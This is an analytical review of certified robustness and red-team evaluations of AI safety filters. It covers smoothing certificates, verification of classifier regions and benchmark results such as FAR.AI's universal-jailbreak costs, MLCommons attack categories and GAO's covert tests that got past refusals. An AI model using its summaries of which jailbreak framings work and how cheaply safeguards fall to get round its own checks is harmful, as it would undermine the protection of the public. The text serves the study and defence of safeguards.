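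The certificate also multiplies the possible loss of votes, $1-u$, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the verdicts are after substitution. In the refund example, a 95% vote certifies three replaced words if $\gamma$ is 1 and ten if it is 0.5. The result is an estimate rather than a certificate unless a tester can prove that the value of $\gamma$ holds for every attack.

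Deleting words instead of masking them makes it possible to cover insertions too, because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same remainder. The certificate then uses edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Earlier methods deleted the same share of every text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, delete a larger share $\psi$ of longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognizable:

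$$\psi(n) = \max\!\left(\psi_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

With $\psi_{\min} = 0.9$ and $k = 20$, a 200-word email loses 90% of its words on average and a 2,000-word email loses 99%, so about 20 words remain in each. The researchers tested the method on review ratings, film reviews, unreliable news and spam. Spam filtering is the closest of these to safety filtering, because spammers also reword messages to avoid detection. The average certified edit distance rose by more than 50%, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2%.

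Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts inside the certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text, only about five more certified edits would produce an increase that large. RoBERTa, the model they smoothed, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10 million ways to replace a single token in a text of that length.

If a rewrite replaces $r$ words, the chance that a copy loses all of them is $\psi^r$, and this must exceed one half for a certificate. To certify a 14-word rewrite, the filter would have to delete more than 95% of the text, leaving less than one word of a 20-word message on average. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

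### Shaping the noise to fit real data

Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction, although real pictures differ mainly in a few directions. Faces, for example, vary in pose and skin tone rather than in the random speckle that Gaussian noise produces. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) add more noise in the directions where real data vary more. The "manifold" in the title is the thin region of the input space where real examples lie.

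For each input, the method finds the 500 most similar examples in a stored dataset. It then computes the directions in which those examples vary and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each one. The noise in direction $j$ has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda_j}$.

The radius formula requires equal noise in every direction, so the method rescales the space by dividing each direction by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. This step is called whitening. In the rescaled space the noise is round again, and the usual formula gives a radius $r$. Undoing the rescaling stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid, which extends from the input by

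$$r\sqrt{\lambda_j} \quad \text{in direction } j.$$

Suppose similar examples vary with a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a lower bound of 0.99, the rescaled radius is 1.16. The certified region extends 2.33 in the first direction and 0.12 in the second.

The largest gains came in a concept space. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a picture with a long list of concept scores, most of them zero. They added noise to those scores and fed them to an ImageNet classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the vote gave the right label and a certificate of any size.

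| Noise setting $\sigma$ | Ordinary smoothing | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.10 | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 63.8% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary smoothing abstained on every picture at a noise setting of 0.5. But ordinary and manifold noise don't cause the same amount of disturbance at the same setting. In one example at a setting of 1, ordinary noise moved the list of concept scores by 90.27, while manifold noise moved it by 5.15.

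Niazi and colleagues measured the effect of this difference for a classifier that detects smiles in photos of faces. At a setting of 0.5, the typical size of the noise was 194 for ordinary smoothing and 30 for manifold smoothing. They then ran two fairer comparisons using noise of the same overall size as the manifold noise. One spread the noise over all directions, and the other spread it evenly over the directions the manifold method uses.

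| Noise setting $\sigma$ | Ordinary | Same size, all directions | Same size, same directions | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| 1.00 | 45% | 47% | 82% | 86% |

At a noise level of 0.5, matching the size of the noise removes 35 of the 46 percentage points between the two methods. At 1, it removes only 2 of 41, so the choice of directions matters a great deal when the noise is strong. Shaping the noise within those directions adds 2 to 4 points, or two to four pictures in a test of 100. The paper reports no matched comparison for the concept space, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 63.8% and 0% comes from gentler noise.

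Small samples are a lesser concern. The face results use 100 pictures, but the advantage remained in tests of up to 1,000, and the detailed concept-space results cover 5,000. Each certificate used only 100 noisy copies, which limits the radius but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

Ordinary smoothing's 45% also shows that a large certified radius doesn't mean a classifier is accurate. With strong noise, the classifier labeled essentially every face "no smile", which was right for 45 of the 100. It never abstained, and its certified radius kept growing with the noise. A smoothed safety filter could fail in the same way, by allowing every input and certifying each decision at a large radius.

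### Natural variation and chosen variation

Niazi and colleagues explicitly target natural variation rather than adversarial changes, and they don't test safety filtering. In their closest task, CLIP matches photos with captions, and some of the wrong captions contain an alarming word, such as "minefield". Without smoothing, CLIP ranked the right caption first for 41.3% of photos. At a setting of 0.1, it did so for 41.5% with manifold smoothing and 3.1% with ordinary smoothing, so the advantage of manifold smoothing was mostly that it didn't reduce accuracy.

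An attacker has no reason to stay within natural variation. The face pictures have 150,528 brightness values, but the certified ellipsoid extends in at most 500 directions and has zero width in the rest, so a slight change to a single pixel would almost certainly fall outside it. The ellipsoid is long in the directions in which ordinary photos vary, but it gives no guarantee against the kind of pixel attack that defeated LAION's detector.

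A more basic problem is that the proof keeps the noise shape measured at the original input even after the attacker changes the input. An operator sees only the rewritten input, so the filter would have to measure the shape from that input's neighbors. That gives a different smoothed classifier, which the proof doesn't cover. Ordinary smoothing avoids this problem because it uses the same noise for every input. Niazi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that certificates can fail when the noise depends on the input, unless the noise changes slowly from one input to the next.

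Natural variation can also change the correct label. In the researchers' sample pictures for a smile-detection task, the manifold noise altered smiles and opened or closed mouths. If the person has stopped smiling, a certificate that the verdict stays "smile" guarantees a wrong answer. For a safety filter, the stored examples most similar to a request for weapons instructions might well include weapons journalism. The ellipsoid would then stretch towards text that the filter should allow.

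### Certifying against concept flips

Zhang and colleagues, whose bird and object classifiers appeared earlier, also computed a certificate for changes to named concepts. Their smoothed classifier flips each concept in the picture generator independently with probability $\rho$, generates a picture from the result and classifies it. It repeats this many times and returns the majority label. The certified radius is the number of concepts an attacker can flip without changing that label.

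Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1 and the attacker flips one concept. Before the attack, that concept was in its original state in 90% of the noisy copies. Afterwards, it is in that state in only 10%. In the worst case, the classifier gives the candidate label to every copy with the concept in its original state and to only some of the others. If the candidate's share was $p$, with $p$ at least 0.9, its share after the attack is still at least

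$$0.1 + 9\,(p - 0.9).$$

One flip could lower a share of 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Certifying against one flip requires a share above 94.4%, and the threshold rises to 99.4% for two flips and 99.93% for three.

At this noise level, the average certified radius for birds was at most 0.002 flips for both the standard classifier and the concept bottleneck, so almost no picture was certified against even one flip. For RIVAL-10, which has ten broad categories, the average was about 1.8 flips. That is close to the maximum, because even 1,000 unanimous votes can't establish a share of 99.93%.

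The certified radius depends partly on how many samples the tester draws. When Zhang and colleagues added five dissimilar categories to RIVAL-10, the average radius fell below 1, although the smoothed labels still matched the reference for every picture. The procedure divides its permitted error among the categories, so with 15 categories, 1,000 unanimous votes are no longer enough to certify a second flip.

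A larger radius isn't necessarily better because, as in the researchers' other concept-flip tests, changing a concept can change the correct verdict. Suppose the children's hospital's filter has "clown" on its list of concepts. If a picture blocked for showing a clown had a certified radius of one, the filter would have to keep blocking it after the clown was removed, so the right radius for that picture is zero.

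A more useful certificate would cover only flips of concepts that are irrelevant to the policy, such as the color of the curtains. A separate test would check that removing the clown changes the verdict. Somebody would have to decide which concepts belong in each group, which is harder for weapons instructions than for clowns because a concept such as "historical" may be irrelevant in one request and decisive in another.

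## Can a whole region of harmful meaning be verified?

Smoothing certificates cover the neighborhood of one input, and most rewrites fall outside it. A tester can instead collect many examples of one kind of harm, draw a region around them and try to prove that the filter blocks every point inside. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* on three toxic-text classifiers they had trained from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

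They drew the region in the classifier's last layer rather than among texts. Each classifier has an encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers $x$, and a head, which turns that list into a score:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

An activation probe uses the same formula, in which the total inside the brackets is the pre-activation. If training has worked, harmful texts lie close together in this layer even when they share no words. One region could then cover rewrites that a norm ball around a single input would not include.

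### Why one corner is enough

The simplest region is a box. The tester runs the harmful examples through the encoder and records the lowest value $l_i$ and the highest value $u_i$ of each coordinate $i$ of their embeddings. The box contains every point whose coordinates all fall within those limits.

To certify the box, the tester needs its lowest score. The function $\sigma$ is monotonic, meaning that a higher pre-activation always gives a higher score, so the lowest score occurs where the pre-activation is lowest. The pre-activation is a sum with one term for each number, and inside a box each number can vary independently of the others. The tester can therefore minimize each term separately, taking the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative:

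$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i).$$

These choices give the corner of the box with the lowest score. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. Otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. The last layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a box there has $2^{4096}$ corners, but the formula finds the lowest-scoring one without checking the others.

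Take the weights (2, −1), a bias of −0.5 and a box from (0.6, 0.1) to (1.2, 0.5).

| Corner | Pre-activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.1) | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| (1.2, 0.5) | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The worst corner combines the lowest first number with the highest second number. It scores 0.55, so the box is certified at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6.

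Suppose the tester drew this box around three harmful examples at (0.6, 0.1), (0.9, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.5). They lie on a straight line, and the worst corner is some way from all of them. Kezins and colleagues reduce the empty space in the box by rotating it to line up with the directions in which the examples vary most, which they find using singular value decomposition. Here, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the examples. Its lowest score is 0.65, so it passes at 0.6 as well. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the proof is still exact.

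The same arithmetic limits what the proof can add to checking the examples themselves. Along a straight line between two examples, the pre-activation changes linearly, so it never falls below the lower of the two values. If every example scores above the threshold, so does every point between them. Checking the examples therefore certifies the smallest convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains them all. No region that contains a missed example can pass.

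### What happened with real classifiers

Kezins and colleagues trained the classifiers on one safety dataset and built the regions from 10,000 harmful exchanges in another, ToxiGen. They chose two thresholds using a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges. The balanced threshold maximizes the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. The strict threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful exchanges. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

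Besides boxes, they fitted Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to the harmful examples and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the threshold, listed in the table as Gaussian coverage. The false alarm rates follow from their reported accuracy figures.

| Classifier | AUC | Threshold | False alarm rate | Boxes | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
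| BERT, balanced | 0.956 | 0.48 | 6% | All failed | 55% |
| BERT, strict | 0.956 | 0.13 | 59% | All failed | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 0.823 | 0.37 | 25% | All failed | 90% |
| GPT-2, strict | 0.823 | 0.15 | 83% | All failed | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 3% | All failed | 80% |

The single boxes were bound to fail verification because each box contains all the examples used to draw it, including at least one that the classifier missed. The lowest scores among the 10,000 examples were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, well below every threshold in the table. Running the classifiers on the examples would have revealed these misses without a formal proof.

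Kezins and colleagues cite the low scores as evidence that the boxes exposed real misses rather than empty corners. The misses do look real, and one is a list of sexist statements followed by an irrelevant reply. But it would be more informative to draw the box around examples that the classifier catches, then look for misses between them.

They also grouped the examples into clusters and drew a box around each. The clustering method can leave outliers unclustered, so these boxes might have avoided the known misses. These boxes failed too, but the paper reports only one result for each set of boxes, so it is unclear how many clusters failed.

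### Does the box contain the harm?

A certificate for a box is useful only if new harmful texts land inside it and harmless ones don't. To check this, Kezins and colleagues drew boxes from 9,900 of the harmful examples and tested them on the remaining 100 and on 100 harmless ones. Llama's box contained only 23% of the new harmful examples, although Llama had the best AUC. Using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28% but also let in more harmless examples.

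The researchers conclude that Llama spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. The number of dimensions may explain much of the result, however. A new example falls outside the box if even one of its numbers is higher or lower than in all 9,900 others, and for a single number the chance of that is 2 in 9,901. With $d$ independent numbers, the chance of landing inside is

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{9901}\right)^{d}.$$

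This is about 86% for the 768 numbers in the standard version of GPT-2 and 44% for Llama's 4,096. The actual share for GPT-2 was 83%. Real activations aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that Llama's box would have missed many new examples no matter how compactly Llama represented harm. The drop from 44% to 23% may reflect wider spread or result from fitting the rotation to the same examples that define the box.

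GPT-2's box has the opposite fault of containing many harmless examples. Its precision, the share of test examples inside the box that were harmful, was 56%. Since it contained 83 of the 100 harmful examples, it must also have contained about 65 of the 100 harmless ones. (The paper also describes precision as the share of harmless examples left outside the box, which would put 44 inside.) If this box had passed verification, the proof would have guaranteed dozens of false alarms.

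### What the Gaussian figures measure

For a single Gaussian, the coverage depends on the average $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the pre-activation:

$$\text{coverage} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{s}\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, the logarithm converts it into a pre-activation, and $\Phi$ is the same function as in smoothing certificates. If harmful examples have an average pre-activation of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the coverage is 98% at a threshold of 0.5 and 88% at 0.6. With several Gaussians, the coverage is a weighted average of the coverages for each one.

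BERT's figures come from one Gaussian, so they depend only on the average and spread of its pre-activations. The two coverage figures imply that the average harmful example scores roughly 0.5, very close to the balanced threshold of 0.48, which is why a slightly lower threshold would help so much.

At the same threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test examples, far more than the 55% coverage would predict. Either the 10,000 examples are harder than the 100, or a bell curve fits BERT's scores poorly. The researchers could find out which by counting how many of the 10,000 score above 0.48, a simpler measure that doesn't assume the scores follow any particular distribution.

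Llama's 80% depends on a stronger assumption. Describing how all pairs of its 4,096 numbers vary together would take about 8.4 million values, too many to estimate from 10,000 examples, so Kezins and colleagues ignored correlations within each Gaussian. This can make the estimated spread too large or too small. For example, if two numbers each have a variance of 1 and their weights are 2 and −1, the method gives the pre-activation a variance of 5. The true variance is 1 if the numbers have a perfect positive correlation and 9 if they have a perfect negative one.

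Even with a perfect fit, the coverage would describe random draws from the fitted distribution, not inputs that an attacker chooses.

### The missing link to text

The method verifies only the head. Whether a reworded request falls inside a certified box depends on the encoder, which the proof does not constrain. An operator has to run the encoder to find out whether a new message is in the box, and one more multiplication then gives the message's score. The certificate would add information only if it came with a proof about which messages fall inside the box.

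The gap also makes failures hard to interpret, because nobody can convert a failing corner back into a sentence, and the corner may be a point that no message reaches. The certificates also don't cover harms missing from the examples. All the regions in this study concern toxicity, so even a perfect result would not cover weapons instructions or privacy violations.

### Boxes around rewrites

Kezins and colleagues adapted their rotated boxes from *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023), a tool that prepares text classifiers for verification. ANTONIO generates rewrites of a sentence and draws a box around the embeddings of the sentence and its rewrites. This ties the box more closely to text, because at least some points in it represent sentences that somebody could type.

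The classifier on top of the embeddings is a small network with a hidden layer, so the corner shortcut no longer works. Such a network can compute $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Between −1 and 1, this function is 1 at both ends but 0 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss the lowest point. Verification programs handle this in two main ways. Some calculate a range for each unit and pass the ranges forward, which is fast but can give ranges wider than the true ones. In the example, each term ranges from 0 to 1, so the method allows a total of up to 2, although the true maximum is 1. Other programs split each unit into its two straight pieces and check every case, which is exact but slow.

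In their fuller study, Casadio and colleagues compared boxes of different sizes, using the same chatbot and medical questions as their test of small cubes. A single box around a whole class, trimmed to leave out sentences from the other class, never passed verification, even after training to make the classifier more robust. When they split each class into 50 to 250 clusters, at most 6% of the boxes passed. By contrast, after robust training, the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 88.4% of the boxes around one medical question and its rewrites.

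On the same network and boxes, the verifier Marabou certified 82.2%, ERAN 57.4% and CORA 29.1%. A box that a loose verifier can't certify may therefore be safe, whereas a failure under the corner formula always identifies a real point below the threshold.

Most new variants still fell outside the boxes. The medical boxes contained 28.7% of them, and the boxes around chatbot questions with word-level changes contained 47.7%. These shares include boxes that failed verification. If the certified boxes contained variants at the same rate as the others, the guarantee would cover about 25% of the medical variants and 22% of the chatbot ones.

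In a later experiment in the same study, a higher share of medical rewrites (70.6%) fell inside certified boxes. But the paper defines the test rewrites in the same way as the ones used to draw the boxes, and the figure is close to the share of boxes that passed (73.5%). It probably reflects how many boxes passed rather than how well they cover new wording.

### Verified and wrong

Mistakes in rewrites also carry over to the box drawn around them. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 pairs of originals and variants. For chatbot questions reworded by a language model, one person judged that 20% of the variants needed a different label and the other judged that 24% did, though they often disagreed about which ones. If each rewrite independently has a 20% chance of needing a different label, 67% of boxes drawn around five rewrites contain at least one text that should get the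 opposite verdict. A filter proven to give the same verdict across such a box must be wrong about at least one text in it.

The researchers propose measuring this problem with the embedding error, the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. It was at most 3 boxes in 3,400. But they looked only for variants of sentences that began in the other class, so they couldn't detect a sentence that began in the right class and left it when rewritten, which is the error the two people found so often.

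Formal verification needs a specification, a precise statement of which inputs should get which verdict. An exact specification of harm would itself be a perfect filter, so researchers use substitutes. Kezins and colleagues use a set of examples, and ANTONIO uses a procedure for generating rewrites. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies the risk of generated text, defines risk by the labels of a guard model, so the certified risk leaves out any reworded threat that the guard misses.

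Other researchers specify a distribution of prompts and prove a statistical claim about it. *BEAVER* (2025) combines each harmful request with 100 to 200 adversarial contexts and samples from the result to certify a language model's risk. *Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for specifying such distributions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives a certificate for safety judges that holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the certification sample. Like Conf-Guard's guarantee, the certificate no longer applies if attackers change their methods.

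### What an end-to-end guarantee would need

A full guarantee would have to start with a set of actual texts. Some earlier verifiers for small networks do this by listing the permitted substitutes for each word. A 20-word message with five substitutes per word has $6^{20}$ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A verifier can cover them all at once by putting a box around each word's options, which creates a region containing every listed rewrite. If the list only offered synonyms for the words in "I want a refund", the region would still exclude "Please reverse the charge".

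The next step, proving where the encoder sends every text in the set, is much harder than checking the head. According to the survey by Casadio and colleagues, verifiers that cover word substitutions or small balls without random sampling had handled networks of up to about a million parameters, including small transformers. BERT's base model has about 110 million. Even α,β-CROWN could handle only tens of millions at the time of the survey. It came first in the 2026 verification contest (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Work on tighter bounds for transformers continues, for example in *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

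Tight bounds matter because slack makes the final box larger. In the two-number example, widening the box by 0.1 on every side lowers the worst pre-activation from 0.2 to −0.1 and the score to 0.475. The box then fails at a threshold of 0.5, even if no real text lies in the added space. In general, widening every side by $e$ lowers the worst pre-activation by $e$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so for a head with thousands of weights, even a little slack may cause the box to fail.

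The proof must also match the software that runs. Computers round numbers, so a point close to the threshold can pass in one program and fail in another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the contest's checks in 2026 because two contradictory answers could both count as correct under the old tolerance for rounding errors. The proof would also have to cover the other steps in a deployed filter, such as splitting text into tokens and cutting off long inputs.

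Finally, someone has to confirm that every text in the set deserves the same verdict. This is easier with word lists than with boxes in an embedding space, because a person can read the listed words. But there are far too many combinations to check one by one, and two substitutions that each preserve the meaning on their own can change it when combined.

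## What do current tests of deployed safeguards measure?

People who use a chatbot don't deal with a filter alone. Their request may pass an input filter, reach a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and lead to an answer that an output filter checks. Meanwhile, the company may watch for accounts that keep breaking its rules. Most public tests send requests to this whole system and record whether a harmful answer comes back. For one harmful request, the attacker's chance of success is

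$$\Pr[\text{input filter allows}] \times \Pr[\text{model answers}] \times \Pr[\text{output filter allows}],$$

where each probability covers only requests that got past the earlier steps. Take two systems without an output filter. In one, the input filter lets through half of the harmful requests and the model answers 2% of those. In the other, the filter lets through 2% and the model answers half. Attackers succeed 1% of the time against both, although one filter misses 25 times as many harmful requests as the other.

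### Separating the filter from the model

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a rare test of a model with and without its biological classifiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received several versions of OpenAI's model before its November release, all with the same trained model but different safeguards. One early version, with the classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests from a benchmark about evading screening. Versions with full safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers were probably responsible for nearly all the refusals on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

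A test of only the finished product would have missed the model's weakness. But SecureBio found it with a fixed benchmark, so the result is better evidence that the classifiers recognize the benchmark's requests than that they would recognize requests reworded to evade them.

Some systems also reveal when they block a request before the model generates anything. Timm, Struppek and colleagues recorded these early blocks in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), when they tested four companies' main models for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The table averages their figures for two sets of harmful requests, all sent without any attack.

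| System | Biology | Cyberattacks | Chemistry | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 1% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 0% | 39% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both withstood every attack in the main test, but apparently in different ways. Claude's early filter blocked all the plain chemistry requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked almost none, so GPT-5.6 Sol's defense against them must have come mainly from the model's training or a later check. The table doesn't show how often the early filters would catch the same requests in a different form.

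### The price of a reusable attack

In their main test, in July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could find a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, which they could combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. All the attacks were static. Some included a follow-up message, but its wording was fixed in advance.

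The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it succeeded on at least four. The attack then had to succeed on at least 12 of 24 further requests. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests, or 75%.

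| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average spend per jailbreak, random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert ones were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. The expert hadn't tuned the attacks to any one model, so this roughly 12-fold difference came from general experience alone.

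In the technical report, a jailbreak counts if it passes in one domain, and none passed in biology on Grok 4.5. The report therefore doesn't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain.

The $58 is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies a total of about $3,700. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find and confirm a first one. In simplified form, the estimate is

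$$\text{cost} \approx c \times \big[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\big] \times \frac{1}{u} \times r.$$

Here $c$ is the price of one query, $s$ is the share of attacks that pass a quick check on eight requests, and $u$ is the share that pass it and then turn out to be universal. The factor $r$ is at least 1 and raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble one another. The 103 is the number of requests an attacker needs to tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one with reasonable confidence.

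Suppose a query costs 2 cents, a tenth of attacks pass the quick check, one in 50 is universal and $r$ is 2. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 queries per attack and tries the equivalent of 100 attacks, which costs $35 in total. Without the quick check, it would cost $206.

Excluding biology, the researchers' estimates range from $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. For cyberattacks on Grok, the estimate is $206, while the average spend per jailbreak was $24. The systems rank in the same order by either method, but the dollar figures depend on how cost is defined.

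### What "more than $14,000" means

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding an attack that works on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200. They start from a statistical rule of thumb that if none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 on average before one worked.

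This limits the average number of tries, so a particular attacker could need fewer. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, about one attacker in four would find one within 100 tries. The limit also applies only to attackers who combine these techniques at random. Someone who adjusts an attack to the system's replies might need fewer tries, but the researchers left such methods out because they were too expensive to run across the whole test.

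I would treat the $14,200 as a rough estimate, because the same figure appears for both companies' systems, for biology on Grok and Gemini, and for attackers with and without the quick check. The formula multiplies the price of a query by the number of queries, and these should differ between the cases.

The judge made the test stricter than the 75% bar suggests. Three automatic graders had to agree that a reply complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. On 600 replies with human labels, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If an attack truly succeeds on a share $t$ of requests, the measured share would be about

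$$0.764\,t + 0.023\,(1-t).$$

An attack would need to succeed about 98% of the time to be scored at 75%. In biology, the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect attack would score only 67% on average and would usually fall short of the 75% bar. Graders may make fewer errors on the clear answers that strong attacks produce, and the early biology filters were strict, so the systems may really be harder to break in biology. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks there is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

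FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The attacks form the basis of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily found version of them reliably gets dangerous help from a system. Competitors already stop the methods that break a failing system. A pass means that the system resisted a sample of static attacks, but the results would not show an attack that worked on 70% of requests.

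### When a weak system looks resilient

The industry consortium MLCommons compares each system with itself. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known attacks. The resilience gap is the fall in the share of safe responses:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe share before} - \text{safe share under attack}.$$

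A small gap can come from strong safeguards or from a system that was already unsafe. The table shows two made-up systems.

| System | Unsafe before | Unsafe under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 12% | 98 − 88 = 10 points |
| B | 30% | 32% | 70 − 68 = 2 points |

System B has the smaller gap, but under attack it gives unsafe responses almost three times as often. Measured results for different kinds of harm show the same effect. For violent crimes, the unsafe share rose from 1.56% on plain requests to 16.67% under attack, a gap of 15.11 points. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, a gap of −2.64 points. The two categories had similar unsafe shares under attack, so nearly all the difference between the gaps comes from the plain requests. Maple and colleagues therefore also grade each system on its unsafe share under attack.

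The baseline for each kind of harm comes from only 192 responses (24 plain requests to each of eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses. MLCommons also picked requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in a screening round, which probably makes the baselines higher and the gap smaller than they would be for typical harmful requests.

Overall, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack.

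One possible reason is that these models have learned to reject the form of a known attack even when the content is harmless, as some guard models did in Bassani and Sanchez's tests. The MLCommons benchmark has no harmless requests rewritten with the same attacks, so its results can't show whether the models are reacting to the form or the content. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the model may have failed to interpret the rewritten request, or that the judge may have failed to interpret the reply.

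The rate of unsafe responses depended heavily on the type of rewrite. It was 35.7% for attacks that put the request into a role-play or template and 32.8% for those that wrapped it in a structured format. Attacks that encoded the text, made small changes to it or told the model directly to ignore its rules had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not much above the baseline. A test limited to disguised spelling would therefore have made these models look much safer than a test of new framings. But the rates for encoded text may be low partly because a model couldn't decode it.

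The eight models have open weights, which anyone can download, and the benchmark tests them directly rather than through products built around them. The results therefore mostly reflect refusal training. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added guardrails to do better.

The benchmark's judge is also much less accurate than FAR.AI's at recognizing safe replies. On human-labeled replies, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark's replies, even if all of them were safe. The benchmark reported only 18.65% as unsafe, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of the safe replies there, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. The judge's actual error rate on the benchmark's replies is unknown.

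If the error rates were the same before and during the attacks, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one. For example, if 16.4% of unsafe replies were passed and 10% of safe ones were flagged, a true gap of 10.3 points would be measured as 7.6. But attacks produce stranger replies, which are harder to judge, so the error rates could rise during the attacks and create a gap where none exists.

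### Attackers who respond to a refusal

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that two of the platforms produced plans for a bombing and two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

The safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators then got around them with common techniques. A static test would have recorded the first refusal as a block.

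GAO also checked the outcome more thoroughly than the automatic benchmarks do, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts to verify that the plans were feasible. The information wasn't new, but GAO is concerned that the platforms assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. An output filter could easily miss this harm, since each piece of information may look harmless on its own.

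GAO's test can't rank the platforms or give a success rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned each platform to one scenario and identified it only by a letter in the results. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured the robustness of several models by how long it takes to jailbreak them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer. By the time of the talk, the team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

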